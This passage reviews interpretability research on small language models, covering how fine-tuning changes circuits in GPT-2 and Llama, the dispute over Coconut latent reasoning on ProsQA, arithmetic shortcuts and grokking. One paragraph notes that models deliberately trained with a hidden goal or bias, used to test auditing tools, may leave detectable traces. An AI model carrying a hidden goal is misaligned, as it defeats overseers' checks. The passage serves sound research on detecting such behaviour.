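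In another version, the target was a random name that wasn't in the sentence. After three passes, GPT-2 still slightly preferred the right name, although the name movers could no longer copy it properly, so a model can keep giving right answers for a while after its mechanism has broken down. When Chhabra and colleagues retrained the damaged models on correct sentences, the original mechanism returned and became stronger than in the pretrained model. They found a similar pattern for a second task, where GPT-2 must produce a number greater than a given one.

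These are the most direct results for GPT-2, but the tasks are unusually favourable to the idea that fine-tuning strengthens existing mechanisms. Pretrained GPT-2 already identifies the indirect object correctly about 98% of the time, so fine-tuning could make it more confident, but it had little left to learn.

### Entity tracking in Llama

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied entity tracking, a task with more room for improvement. The model reads which object is in each of seven boxes, in statements such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and must then complete "Box F contains the". In this version of the task, the objects stay in their boxes.

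Prakash and colleagues compared pretrained Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna was further trained on conversations with users, while Goat and FLoat were further trained on generated arithmetic problems. Goat was trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. None of this training was designed to teach the models about boxes.

The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in pretrained Llama. They then kept the same heads in each fine-tuned model, replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, and measured accuracy.

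| Model | Whole model | The 72 heads | Random circuits of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, pretrained | 66% | 66% | 0% |
| Vicuna | 67% | 65% | 0% |
| Goat | 82% | 73% | 1% |
| FLoat | 82% | 72% | 1% |

The original 72-head circuit recovers 88–89% of the performance of Goat and FLoat, but most of that performance existed before fine-tuning. Goat's accuracy rose by 16 percentage points, and the 72 heads account for only 7 of those points. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat directly, they found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original 72.

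To check whether the heads still had the same functions, the researchers patched values between different inputs. In one test, the first input puts a document, a pot and a cross in three boxes and asks about the first box. The second input has other objects and asks about the third box. If a group of heads carries the position of the right object, inserting its output from the second run into the first should change the answer from "document" to "cross". Two groups of heads passed this test in all four models. Another group uses the position to retrieve the object. The extra heads in Goat and FLoat had the same functions as the original ones.

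### Patching from one model into another

Prakash and colleagues also introduced cross-model activation patching. They run the same question through Goat and Llama, save the outputs of certain heads in Goat, and insert them at the same heads in Llama. If Llama's accuracy rises, the inserted outputs contain something that Llama's own heads didn't provide.

Inserting the output of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama's accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned models. Inserting the output of the heads that pass on its position also raised accuracy substantially, but by less. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improved how the models encode and use positions.

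The result for the position heads is more informative. The fetching heads affect the output directly, so patching them could transfer the right answer however Goat had found it. The position heads work earlier, and Llama's own later heads still have to use their output. The patch could easily have failed, because fine-tuning might have changed the format in which the heads store information. Its success suggests that the two models still share a format.

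Chhabra and colleagues used a variant of this method on GPT-2, transferring only the attention patterns. With patterns from the fine-tuned model, the heads of the original circuit performed their functions better in the pretrained model too.

In the Llama study, Prakash and colleagues searched only for attention heads and treated every MLP as part of the circuit. When they tested the original circuit in Goat, it therefore used Goat's MLPs as well as Goat's versions of the 72 heads. The table can show that the same heads matter in both models, but it would not reveal a new computation inside the MLPs.

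More recently, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) also traced several biases to a single pretrained mechanism that later training adjusts.

### When the pretrained model does badly

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that both studies used tasks the pretrained model could already do, or fine-tuned it on something else. They chose five kinds of arithmetic and mathematical problem on which pretrained models did badly. Accuracy ranged from 15.7% to 39.75% before fine-tuning and from 79.2% to 100% after. They worked mainly with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and repeated the analysis on other models.

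For each stage of fine-tuning, they identified a circuit by estimating the importance of every connection between components:

*importance = |(value on altered input − value on normal input) × average gradient|*

Wang and colleagues approximated the effect of patching each connection without running a separate experiment for each one. They kept the top 5% of connections, then counted how many components and connections entered or left the circuit during fine-tuning. Relative to their initial numbers, the connections changed two to three times as much as the components. Most changes were in the middle and later layers, while the early layers stayed nearly the same. They conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit mainly by rewiring existing components.

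Some of the difference between components and connections is expected from the counting method. A component has many connections and normally stays in the circuit as long as one of them does, so connections can be added or removed without changing the list of components. A connection can also enter the top 5% because its strength rose slightly. The counts alone therefore can't distinguish a new algorithm from an old one whose parts have changed in strength.

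A training experiment gives better evidence that the layers that change most are important for learning the tasks. Wang and colleagues gave more trainable LoRA weights to the five layers where the connections had changed most. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, this gave 82.7% accuracy, against 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random. On number sequences, the figures were 92.2% and 81.7%. The experiment doesn't show what these layers compute.

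Circuits are also hard to interpret in a model that usually gets the answer wrong. Wang and colleagues found circuits that reproduced at least about 78% of the pretrained model's performance, but because that performance was poor, the circuits don't show how a model does arithmetic correctly. They did stay more stable than circuits in a random network when the researchers altered some of the problems, so they probably reflect something real about how the pretrained model handles numbers.

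### Predicting the mechanism in advance

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Interpretability* that the neurons that look important in a pretrained model differ drastically from those that matter after fine-tuning on a new task. If they are right, fine-tuning on new tasks does not just strengthen what is already there, and researchers can't rely on the pretrained model to show which neurons will matter. This is a practical problem for methods that choose neurons before fine-tuning and then train only those.

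Their alternative is to estimate where fine-tuning is heading. They first fine-tune the model very lightly, using 1% of the training data and 1% of the usual learning rate. This gives a direction of change in the weights, which they extend to estimate each neuron's importance at the end of training:

*importance after ≈ importance before + ½ (slope now + slope at estimated end) × total change in weights*

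The slope is how fast a neuron's importance changes as the weights change. Nobody knows in advance how far the weights will move, so the researchers try ten distances and average the results. They tested the method on Mistral-7B and larger models, and report that it selects better neurons to train than existing methods do.

Success at this would show that pretrained weights and a small sample of data largely determine which neurons a model will recruit, but not that the mechanism already exists before fine-tuning. The approach may also have limits for GPT-2. In Li and colleagues' permutation experiments, copies of pretrained GPT-2 learned two different algorithms depending on the order of the training data. An average over both outcomes might not describe either algorithm.

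### Scoring zero and half solving a task

Differences in starting accuracy may partly explain why these results differ. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 could already identify indirect objects and Llama could answer two thirds of the box questions. Fine-tuning mostly strengthened or extended existing circuits in both models. The connections changed more in Wang and colleagues' models, which began with low scores. The studies also differ in their models, tasks and methods, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

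A plausible explanation for the pattern is that when a head already copies the right name some of the time, copying it more strongly helps immediately, so training pushes the head in that direction from the first update. If no component does anything useful for the task, training must first build one from what the model already has.

A score of zero is harder to interpret than a score of 50%, because it can have several causes:

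- The model may have the ability but not know what the input is asking for, which could be why pretrained GPT-2 got none of Hou and colleagues' lists right.
- It may have the parts of a mechanism without the connections between them. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the pretrained model solved only 0.9% of two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, and fine-tuning raised this to as much as 67.2%. Of the 100 most important connections for these problems, 69 were also among the top 100 when the researchers merged the circuits for the two separate steps.
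- It may have nothing relevant at all, in which case fine-tuning has to build the mechanism.

Accuracy can't distinguish these cases. For the list task, a researcher could put several solved lists in the prompt and check whether pretrained GPT-2 then does better than chance. They could also patch the outputs of heads from the fine-tuned model into the pretrained one. If patching a few early heads makes pretrained GPT-2 rank numbers correctly, its later layers could already use the information those heads supply.

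In the letter-counting experiments, models that had hardly practised counting b's learned a shortcut that relied on their ability to count a's, while models with more practice learned the intended procedure from the same kind of data. A GPT-2 that starts with little or no ability at a synthetic task may therefore be more likely to solve it by redirecting a related ability, especially if the data contains a regularity that the researchers missed.

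For addition, the fine-tuned model probably combines mechanisms from pretraining with ones learned during fine-tuning. GPT-2's pretrained embeddings already contain usable remainders, but this doesn't show whether the pretrained model also had the later steps that combine those remainders with the size of the sum.

### Traces of the fine-tuning data

Beyond the mechanism for the task, fine-tuning can also affect how a model processes everything else. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that after training on one narrow kind of data, activation differences carry readable traces of that data, even on unrelated text. Researchers compute these differences by running the same text through the pretrained and fine-tuned models and subtracting the first model's internal values from the second's.

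When GPT-2 is fine-tuned only on lists of numbers, a difference from the pretrained model may reflect a general tendency to predict numbers, whatever the input, rather than part of the mechanism for ranking them. Researchers can check this by also running ordinary sentences through both models. A difference that appears equally strongly on lists and sentences is unlikely to be a step in finding the second smallest number.

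The traces also make narrowly fine-tuned models less realistic test cases. Researchers sometimes train a model to have a particular behaviour, such as a bias or a hidden goal, and then test whether their tools can detect it. If the training leaves a trace that appears whatever text the model processes, a tool may succeed by detecting the trace instead of the behaviour. The same tool could fail on a model that learned the behaviour gradually, among billions of unrelated examples.

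Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data is an obvious precaution because it trains the model to keep handling other inputs as before. Jain and colleagues tried something similar with their letter-counting models, drawing 50%, 10% or 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples from the first stage of training. The models learned the new task about equally well with each mixture. Models that had rarely been trained to count b's before fine-tuning lost more of their old performance when the share of old examples was low. The experiment measured performance on the old task, so it doesn't show how much mixing would weaken traces on unrelated text.

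## Removing the hidden reasoning steps: the dispute over GPT-2 on ProsQA

Most of the fine-tuned GPT-2 models described so far had to answer in a single pass through their layers. Writing out a chain of thought gives a model more passes. Latent reasoning keeps the extra passes but replaces the written steps with latent tokens, as in the CODI model that Aswal and colleagues studied.

In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues reported that GPT-2, fine-tuned to reason with latent tokens, solved a logic task called ProsQA almost perfectly. They suggested that it was following several lines of reasoning at once. In April 2026, two studies removed the latent tokens and found that GPT-2 did about as well without them.

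### ProsQA and PrOntoQA

A ProsQA question lists relationships between invented categories and asks which of two categories something belongs to. A very short one might read, "Every dap is a wib. Every dap is a zill. Every wib is a norp. Rex is a dap. Is Rex a norp or a gant?" The answer is norp, by the path dap → wib → norp. Zill is a dead end. Real questions contain dozens of statements and take three to six steps to answer. A program generated 17,886 of them for training, 300 for validation and 500 for testing.

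Hao and colleagues designed ProsQA because an older task, PrOntoQA, has fewer wrong paths and so tests search less well. PrOntoQA uses the same kind of invented categories, but the model has to judge whether a statement such as "Max is not wooden" is true or false.

### How Coconut replaces written steps

Hao and colleagues called their method Coconut. It changes what the model receives as its next input:

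*written reasoning: next input = embedding of the token the model has just chosen*

*latent reasoning: next input = final-layer vector at the current position*

The model learns this in stages, starting with questions that have all the reasoning steps written out. In the next stage, one latent token replaces the first written step, then two latent tokens replace the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remain. The training loss covers only the remaining written steps and the answer, so the latent tokens have no direct training target.

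CODI, a later method, has no such stages. It trains a single model to reason both in writing and with latent tokens, and pushes the model's internal values at one key token to match in both cases. It also passes each vector through a small extra network before feeding it back.

Hao and colleagues reported that GPT-2 reached 97.0% accuracy on ProsQA with Coconut, compared with 77.5% with written reasoning and 76.7% when trained to answer immediately. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) repeated the training in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* and got similar figures of 98.0%, 74.2% and 76.0%. In their replication, Coconut also used far fewer tokens than written reasoning, about 16 per question instead of 52.

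### The claim that GPT-2 searches several paths at once

A written step has to name one category. If the model writes "Rex is a zill", it has picked the wrong category to follow. A latent token doesn't have to correspond to a single word, so it could in principle represent wib and zill together, which researchers call superposition.

Hao and colleagues looked for signs of search by applying the logit lens to the latent tokens. The first latent token gave most of its probability to one category and some to a second and third, while the second token's distribution was more concentrated. They also let the model switch to written reasoning after a few latent tokens and measured the probabilities of the possible next steps. The pattern of probabilities looked like a search through a tree.

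In 2025, Hanlin Zhu and colleagues showed in theory how a two-layer transformer could carry out such a search:

*latent token i = average of the embeddings of the categories reachable in i steps*

Suppose every category has an embedding of length 1, at right angles to all the others. After one step from dap, the latent token is the average of the embeddings for wib and zill. Its inner product is 0.5 with each of those two embeddings and 0 with every other, so later computation can recover the whole set. The next step follows all the arrows out of that set at once. This is a breadth-first search, so it doesn't require choosing a branch before the answer is found.

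Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model from scratch on a modified ProsQA. Its latent tokens had larger inner products with reachable categories than with unreachable ones. This supports the theory for their model, but Hao and colleagues had fine-tuned a pretrained 12-layer GPT-2.

### GPT-2 without its latent tokens

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small with Coconut. The model scored 99.0% with six latent tokens. Given only the question, with no latent tokens, it scored 96.6% when it had to write the answer and 99.0% in the current version of the paper, which compares the probabilities of the two options. These figures come from one training run.

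Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also measured how much probability each latent token gives to the correct next step, its wrong alternatives, the final answer and all other categories. In a GPT-2 that reasons in writing, the correct next step dominates early on and the final answer dominates only at the end, which shows that the measurement can detect step-by-step reasoning. In the Coconut model, the final answer dominates from the start. They conclude that GPT-2 finds the answer while reading the question and then copies it from one latent token to the next.

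When the model had to write the answer itself, there were 17 exceptions among the 500 test questions, which it got right with latent tokens and wrong without them. On these questions, the final answer received only 25–35% of the probability, so the latent tokens may help in a few hard cases.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed the latent tokens more gradually. They cut the reasoning short after zero to five tokens, forced the model to answer, and compared that answer with the one it gives after all six. They recorded how much of the reasoning the model needs before its answer stops changing. In a second test, they replaced each of the six tokens with its average over many questions, which removes whatever is specific to the current question. The table gives their results for GPT-2 small.

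| Task | Method | Share of latent tokens needed for a stable answer (%) | Change in accuracy with averaged tokens (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA | Coconut | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ProsQA | CODI | 4.0 | +0.2 |
| PrOntoQA | Coconut | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| PrOntoQA | CODI | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Arithmetic | Coconut | 69.0 | −26.0 |
| Arithmetic | CODI | 53.6 | −31.5 |

For comparison, the model that reasons in writing needed 97.7% of its steps on ProsQA.

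Early stopping shows that GPT-2 can do without latent tokens on ProsQA, but it might still use them when it has them. The test with averaged tokens makes that unlikely, because all six positions were available and accuracy did not fall when their contents stopped depending on the question. The arithmetic results show that both tests can detect when latent tokens matter.

These findings also suggest a different reading of the original evidence. Hao and colleagues didn't report which category ranked highest at the first latent token. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, it was the model's final answer. In the case study that looked like a tree search, the model could continue with written steps, as its staged training had taught it to do. Dilgren and Wiegreffe believe that if Hao and colleagues had forced the model to answer immediately, they would have found that it needed no reasoning tokens.

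### One model, three ways of answering

If the latent tokens do nothing on ProsQA, something else must explain Coconut's 22-point lead over a GPT-2 trained to answer directly. The obvious differences are that Coconut was trained on the correct reasoning steps, while the direct-answer model was not, and that Coconut was trained for 50 epochs instead of 25.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained single models to answer in three ways, using a method that Cywiński and colleagues had introduced in 2025. A marker after the question tells the model whether to answer at once, reason in writing or use latent tokens. For Coconut, the training loss is the sum of the three:

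*loss = latent-reasoning loss + written-reasoning loss + direct-answer loss*

All three ways of answering then share the same weights and the same training data. These are the results for GPT-2 on ProsQA.

| Way of answering | Separately trained models (%) | Three-way model with Coconut (%) | Three-way model with CODI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 76.0 | 94.2 | 79.8 |
| Written steps | 74.2 | 88.2 | 72.6 |
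| Latent tokens | 98.0 (Coconut), 81.6 (CODI) | 94.2 | 80.0 |

Coconut no longer has an advantage over answering directly, mainly because the direct answers improved by 18 points, while the latent answers fell by about 4. With the right training, GPT-2 can evidently learn to solve most ProsQA questions in a single forward pass. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of training on the reasoning steps from that of training for more epochs.

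Coconut's lead over written reasoning is less stable than the original result suggests. It is 23.8 points in one replication, 13.7 in the other, and 6.0 in the three-way model, where answering at once also beats written reasoning. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues got 85.3% from a GPT-2 that reasons in writing, compared with 77.5% and 74.2% for the other two groups. They trained it for 50 passes instead of 25 and report the best checkpoint's score on the validation questions, whereas the 74.2% is a test score. Writing out the steps may hurt on this task because one wrong step can spoil the rest of the chain.

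### What GPT-2 might be doing instead

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues describe the fine-tuned model's behaviour as a shortcut. The model does skip the latent steps, but neither study shows that it answers without searching. Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that it might search while it processes the question.

This is plausible for a network with 12 layers. Brinkmann and colleagues' six-layer transformer climbed as many as five edges of a tree in a single pass, and ProsQA paths have three to six edges. ProsQA is harder in one respect, because a category can have several parents, so a backward search has to branch. GPT-2 could also have learned a simpler rule that relies on some regularity in how the program builds its graphs. Researchers could test for this by generating questions with longer paths, or with wrong options that are as well connected as the right ones. They could also patch at the positions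 of the intermediate categories, because a model that follows the path should change its answer when one of them changes.

### The two-layer model trained from scratch

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran the same tests on small transformers trained from scratch and got a very different result. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with latent tokens and 13.8% without. Its latent tokens mostly favoured the correct next step but also gave considerable probability to the wrong alternatives, and the favoured category changed from one step to the next. They take this as a sign of superposition and conclude that it appears only in models trained from scratch.

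They offer two reasons: pretraining teaches a model to commit to one token in its last layers, and larger models have enough capacity to find shortcuts.

Pretraining is only one of several differences between the two experiments, however:

| | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | Model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Pretrained | Random |
| Layers | 12 | 2 in the main comparison |
| Task | ProsQA in words | Simplified ProsQA |
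| Vocabulary | About 50,000 tokens | 40 symbols |
| Training | Latent tokens gradually replace written steps | After i latent tokens, predict the i-th category on the path |

Depth may matter most. A two-layer network can do very little in one pass, so it needs the latent tokens to run its layers again. Six latent tokens let information go through 14 layers in sequence. GPT-2 already has 12 layers and may not need the repetition.

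Results for deeper models fit this explanation, at least in part. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained models of four depths with three seeds each, and report these averages and standard deviations:

| Layers | With latent tokens (%) | Without (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0 ± 0.9 | 30.9 ± 8.4 | 65.1 ± 9.0 |
| 4 | 96.9 ± 1.2 | 33.2 ± 25.0 | 63.7 ± 23.7 |
| 8 | 83.4 ± 2.5 | 67.9 ± 5.5 | 15.4 ± 3.1 |
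| 12 | 71.7 ± 8.8 | 54.4 ± 23.4 | 17.3 ± 26.8 |

The two-layer model depends on latent tokens across seeds, though 13.8% is an unusually low score. At 12 layers, GPT-2's depth, the difference varies so much that it could easily be zero. Starting from random weights therefore doesn't guarantee that a model uses its latent tokens.

Depth can't be the whole explanation either, because GPT-2 scores 99.0% without latent tokens, while the 12-layer models trained from scratch average 54.4%. The models trained from scratch do fairly badly even with latent tokens, so they may have trained poorly, and any shortcut they found didn't work very well.

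The direct test would be to train a 12-layer GPT-2 from random weights on the original ProsQA, using the same stages as the fine-tuned model, so that only the starting weights differ.

### How could a two-option question give 13.8%?

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues don't say how they scored the two-layer model, which got 13.8% of the questions right. It is more likely that they let it choose freely among all 40 symbols, where a random guess would be right only 2.5% of the time. If they had compared only the two options, guessing should get about 50%, and a score of 13.8% would mean that the model preferred the wrong option 86% of the time. Some of their very narrow models also score below 50% even with latent tokens, which is easier to explain if the models could answer with any symbol.

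In that case, the headline contrast is between scores measured in different ways. The 99.0% for GPT-2 without latent tokens comes from comparing two options, while the 13.8% probably doesn't. GPT-2's earlier score of 96.6%, when it had to write the answer itself, would be the fairer comparison. The gap is still very large, but comparing the two options for the small model as well could narrow it.

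The training schedule also makes the small model's wrong answers hard to interpret. The model learned to output the first category on the path after one latent token, the second after two, and so on, so there is little reason to expect it to output the last one without latent tokens. It may instead output a category near the start of the path, which counts as a wrong answer but doesn't show that the model has no information about the right one. A breakdown of its wrong answers would help show whether this happens.

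### Does pretraining destroy superposition?

Two other experiments are relevant to the explanation that pretraining makes models commit to one token. In the first, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained a small model from scratch to write out its reasoning, then trained it with latent tokens. The model still showed signs of superposition, so learning to predict written steps is not enough to prevent it. However, the model received far less training on written steps than GPT-2 received on web text.

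In the second experiment, they averaged the embeddings of several random tokens and fed the average to a pretrained model, Qwen2-1.5B. In the last layers, its predictions became concentrated on a few tokens, however many tokens were averaged. In a copy with random weights, the predictions stayed spread out. But an untrained network gives nearly equal scores to all tokens for almost any input, including a single ordinary word, so its spread-out predictions don't show that it preserves a mixture.

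They also studied Soft Thinking, a method that needs no training and feeds a pretrained model a weighted average of the embeddings of its most likely next tokens. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32.5 billion parameters, replacing this average with the single most likely token hardly changed the internal values. The values with and without the replacement had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. However, the weights were usually so uneven that the replacement discarded little information. Their average entropy was 0.18 nats, roughly that of a 95–5 split between two tokens.

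### Deeper candidates at later steps

A later study seems at first to revive the original claim. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, followed the probability of each category in ProsQA over six latent steps. Categories near the start of the path gained support first and those further along gained it later, with a rank correlation of 0.833 between a category's depth and the step at which it gained support. (This is a different team from Chen, Zhu and Wang, who predicted which neurons fine-tuning would recruit.)

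Chen and colleagues' result doesn't conflict with the findings on fine-tuned GPT-2, because their experiments mainly used Zhu and colleagues' symbolic model, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe as a two-layer network trained from scratch. The result agrees with what Rizvi-Martel's team found in their own small models.

Chen and colleagues also intervened on the latent tokens. They replaced one with the embedding of its single most likely category, as if the model had written that category down, and let the reasoning continue. Progress towards the right answer slowed markedly, while a random change of the same size had little effect. This is better evidence for superposition than probabilities alone, because a model that is merely unsure of the next step would also spread its probability over several categories. The control is fairly weak, though, since a random direction in a high-dimensional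 space barely overlaps with the directions the network uses. A sharper test would be to remove just one of the wrong alternatives and check whether the categories reachable from it also lose support.

Even in this model, more steps aren't always better. Once the right answer had ranked highest, later steps changed the top-ranked category with little net benefit. Chen and colleagues report that these steps corrected a wrong answer at a rate of 16.1% and overturned a right one at a rate of 15.6%.

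### Arithmetic, where GPT-2 does use its latent tokens

The arithmetic task in the early-stopping table is GSM8k-Aug, a set of word problems that take one to eight calculations. GPT-2 gets 16.8% right when trained to answer immediately, 33.1% with Coconut, 41.6% with written steps and 42.2% with CODI. Accuracy also depends on the number of latent steps when that number is fixed in advance. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 with CODI scored 36.6% on the related GSM8K benchmark after four steps, 41.2% after five and 42.1% after six.

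This doesn't mean the task itself requires latent tokens. With Coconut, the three-way GPT-2 model scored 22.1% using latent tokens and 22.4% answering immediately. The separately trained Coconut model depends on its latent tokens because it learned to put useful information in them, which the three-way model apparently didn't learn to do. With CODI, latent tokens still gave an advantage of 5.9 points.

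Because the separately trained models do need their latent tokens on arithmetic, Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to read the calculations from those tokens. Suppose someone spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudokus. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In a problem of this kind, 30, 40 and 70 appeared in that order as the top-scoring tokens at three of the Coconut model's positions.

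To check this at scale, they kept the ten highest-scoring tokens at each position and searched backward from the answer, looking in earlier positions for the numbers that produced it, then for the numbers that produced those. They ran the search on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with Coconut and CODI. It found a complete set of expected steps for 65–93% of the correct answers and 24–36% of the wrong ones.

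The highest figure, 93%, is for GPT-2 with Coconut, with numbers in the question counted as already found. If those numbers must also appear in the latent tokens, the figure drops to 65%, and the figures for the other three models drop from 65–71% to 8–17%. These models mostly store intermediate results and not the numbers that go into them, which makes sense, since they can still read those numbers in the question. But counting those numbers as found also makes the search more likely to succeed, because in a typical two-step problem it only has to find one intermediate result among the top ten tokens.

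As a baseline, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for steps from other problems of the same length, and found at least one of five such sets only 2–8% of the time. Most of these sets would fail because they end in the wrong number. A stricter baseline would use wrong calculations that contain the question's own numbers and reach the same answer.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a search that doesn't need to know the expected steps. It proposes a calculation for a latent token, changes one of the numbers in the question, and checks whether the token changes to the new result. For GPT-2 with Coconut, every step passed at least one of three such checks in 93% of correct answers, and all three in 67%. As they acknowledge, this shows that the latent tokens follow the calculation, but not that the model uses them to reach its answer. That gap matters because intermediate results appeared in Aswal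 and colleagues' comparison model without any feedback.

Cywiński and colleagues tested the causal link for CODI on Llama-3.2-1B. Dilgren and Wiegreffe write that these tests used activation patching on three-step problems and confirmed that the model needs the intermediate results, which it stores in its third and fifth latent tokens. Goyal and colleagues reported that GPT-2 with CODI similarly alternates between tokens that store numbers and tokens that calculate with them, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe didn't find this pattern in their Coconut models.

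The step-by-step account weakens for longer problems. For GPT-2 with Coconut, the backward search succeeded on 99% of correctly answered two-step problems but only 38% of correctly answered five-step problems. Liang and Pan (2026) found something similar with CODI on a different arithmetic task. The model stored the intermediate results of short calculations, but in longer calculations the middle results were missing, and the model worked out the last step only when it produced the answer.

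## Controls that decide whether a finding can be trusted

GPT-2 answered ProsQA questions about as well after researchers removed its latent tokens, and this single control changed the explanation of its success. Other findings about small models similarly depend on the training data, the length of training, the probe and the method used to find the circuit.

### Training data that permits a shortcut

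Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chains of addition and subtraction, such as this one:

*a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, c = ?*

All arithmetic was modulo 23, so every number fit in one token. Training problems had up to five steps. One model was trained with the equations always in the order needed to solve them, and another with the equations shuffled.

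The model trained on ordered equations correctly answered every new problem of up to five steps, 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems. Activation patching showed information from the first number moving to the end of each step in turn, in higher and higher layers. When Lin and colleagues changed the numbers in the first two steps but kept the result of the second step the same, the effect faded from the third step on, which is what one would expect if the network passes on only the intermediate result.

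The model trained on shuffled equations solved only about 40% of five-step problems. Its errors depended on how many equations subtract a variable, as in b = 3 − a. The table shows the accuracy of three models, all trained on shuffled equations, on five-step problems with the equations in order. The two pretrained models use a larger GPT-2 with 24 layers. The first row follows from how the program generates problems.

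| Equations that subtract a variable | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of five-step problems in training (%) | 32 | 42 | 21 | 5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-2 from scratch, accuracy (%) | 92 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Pretrained GPT-2, accuracy (%) | 100 | 98 | 99 | 97 | 5 |
| Pretrained GPT-2 with the most training data, accuracy (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 47 |

Lin and colleagues attribute the errors to a shortcut. In the example, a network can ignore the variables and combine the numbers, in any order, using the signs in front of them: 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. But if the second equation is b = 3 − a, the shortcut fails, because the 6 and the 2 must be subtracted and their own equation doesn't show this.

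The model trained from scratch gets only 20% of problems that subtract one variable right, and lack of practice can't explain this because they are the most common kind in its training data. The evidence is less clear for the pretrained model. With the equations in order, it fails only when all four later equations subtract a variable. Such problems make up 0.4% of its five-step training problems, and more data raised its accuracy on them from 5% to 47%. With the equations in reverse order, it also fails when three of them subtract a variable, getting 6% right, but more data raised this to 90%. Guessing would give about 4%. Lin and colleagues conclude that extra data doesn't fix the underlying flaw, but some of the pretrained model's failures may just come from lack of practice.

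The model trained on ordered equations never had to look up a variable by name, because each variable came from the equation just before. It appears to calculate step by step, but its high accuracy is not evidence that it can track variables.

To check for a shortcut, researchers can report accuracy separately for the problems where the shortcut and the intended procedure give different answers. An overall score of around 40% would not show that a model is nearly perfect on one kind of problem and at chance on another.

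### Holding out whole combinations

New test examples can still contain parts that a model has memorised. Suppose the training data includes f = 1 + 2, s = 3 − f. A model that remembers the result, 0, can solve a = 1 + 2, b = 3 − a, c = b + 5 by adding 5 to it. Lin and colleagues therefore removed test problems whose earlier steps, beyond the first one, repeated a calculation from training.

Performance on questions that combine two facts depends heavily on how the data is split between training and testing. Suppose a model learns that Ada's teacher is Ben and that Ben's birthplace is Oslo. It should then be able to name the birthplace of Ada's teacher, even though the question doesn't mention Ben. In these experiments, the model learns every fact individually, but only some of the facts also appear in two-step training questions.

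*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trains an eight-layer GPT-2 from scratch on such data and tests it on four kinds of new question. In the table, a held-out fact is one the model saw only in isolation.

| First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Used in two-step training questions | Used in two-step training questions | Learned, some time after the model has memorised its training data |
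| Held out | Used in two-step training questions | Learned later still |
| Used in two-step training questions | Held out | Not learned |
| Held out | Held out | Not learned |

A random split would contain only the first kind of question, so the model would seem to have learned a general rule for combining facts. The second result is also fragile, since it appeared when 80% of the facts could occur in two-step questions but not when 50% or 30% could.

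Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, had already found an explanation for the failures in a similar model. (This is not the team that studied how circuits change during fine-tuning.) In their eight-layer network, the lower layers look up the first fact and store the intermediate entity, Ben in the example, in layer 5. The upper layers then look up the second fact, so the network needs a second copy of that fact there. Training does not push the network to store this copy if the fact never comes second in the training questions. Even on the questions the network got wrong, layer 5 contained the right intermediate entity.

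Standard transformers can learn to apply a rule to held-out facts when the format of the training data is changed, so failure under one format doesn't show that the architecture can't do it. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) trained a GPT-2-like model from scratch and added a second copy of every fact, with a placeholder token that moved the fact to the position it would occupy as the second step of a question. Accuracy on combinations of held-out facts rose from near zero to perfect.

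The change didn't work when only the held-out facts had extra copies, so training on a fact in the right position isn't enough. The model also failed when its training included no two-step questions. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format connects the held-out facts to those for which the model has learned the rule. They tested only one two-step task, but the result shows that a failure on held-out combinations may come from the training format as well as the architecture.

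### Training that stops too early or too late

Wang and colleagues' model answered over 99% of its training examples correctly after about 14,000 updates. Until then, it had never got more than 9.2% of unseen combinations right, even when both facts had appeared in other two-step questions. Accuracy on these combinations approached 100% only after around 50 times as much training, a pattern of delayed generalisation called grokking.

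The mechanism changed during the delay. When training accuracy peaked, replacing the layer 5 vector for the intermediate entity barely affected the answer, but the effect grew greatly with further training. Wang and colleagues infer that the network first memorised most answers and only later learned to look up two facts in sequence. An analysis after 14,000 updates would have described a mechanism that the network later replaced.

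They explain the change by how much each mechanism has to store. The network they analysed had 40,000 facts and nine two-step training questions for each of the 38,000 facts that weren't held out:

*memorising every answer: 40,000 + 9 × 38,000 = 382,000 items*

*looking up two facts: at most 2 × 40,000 = 80,000 items*

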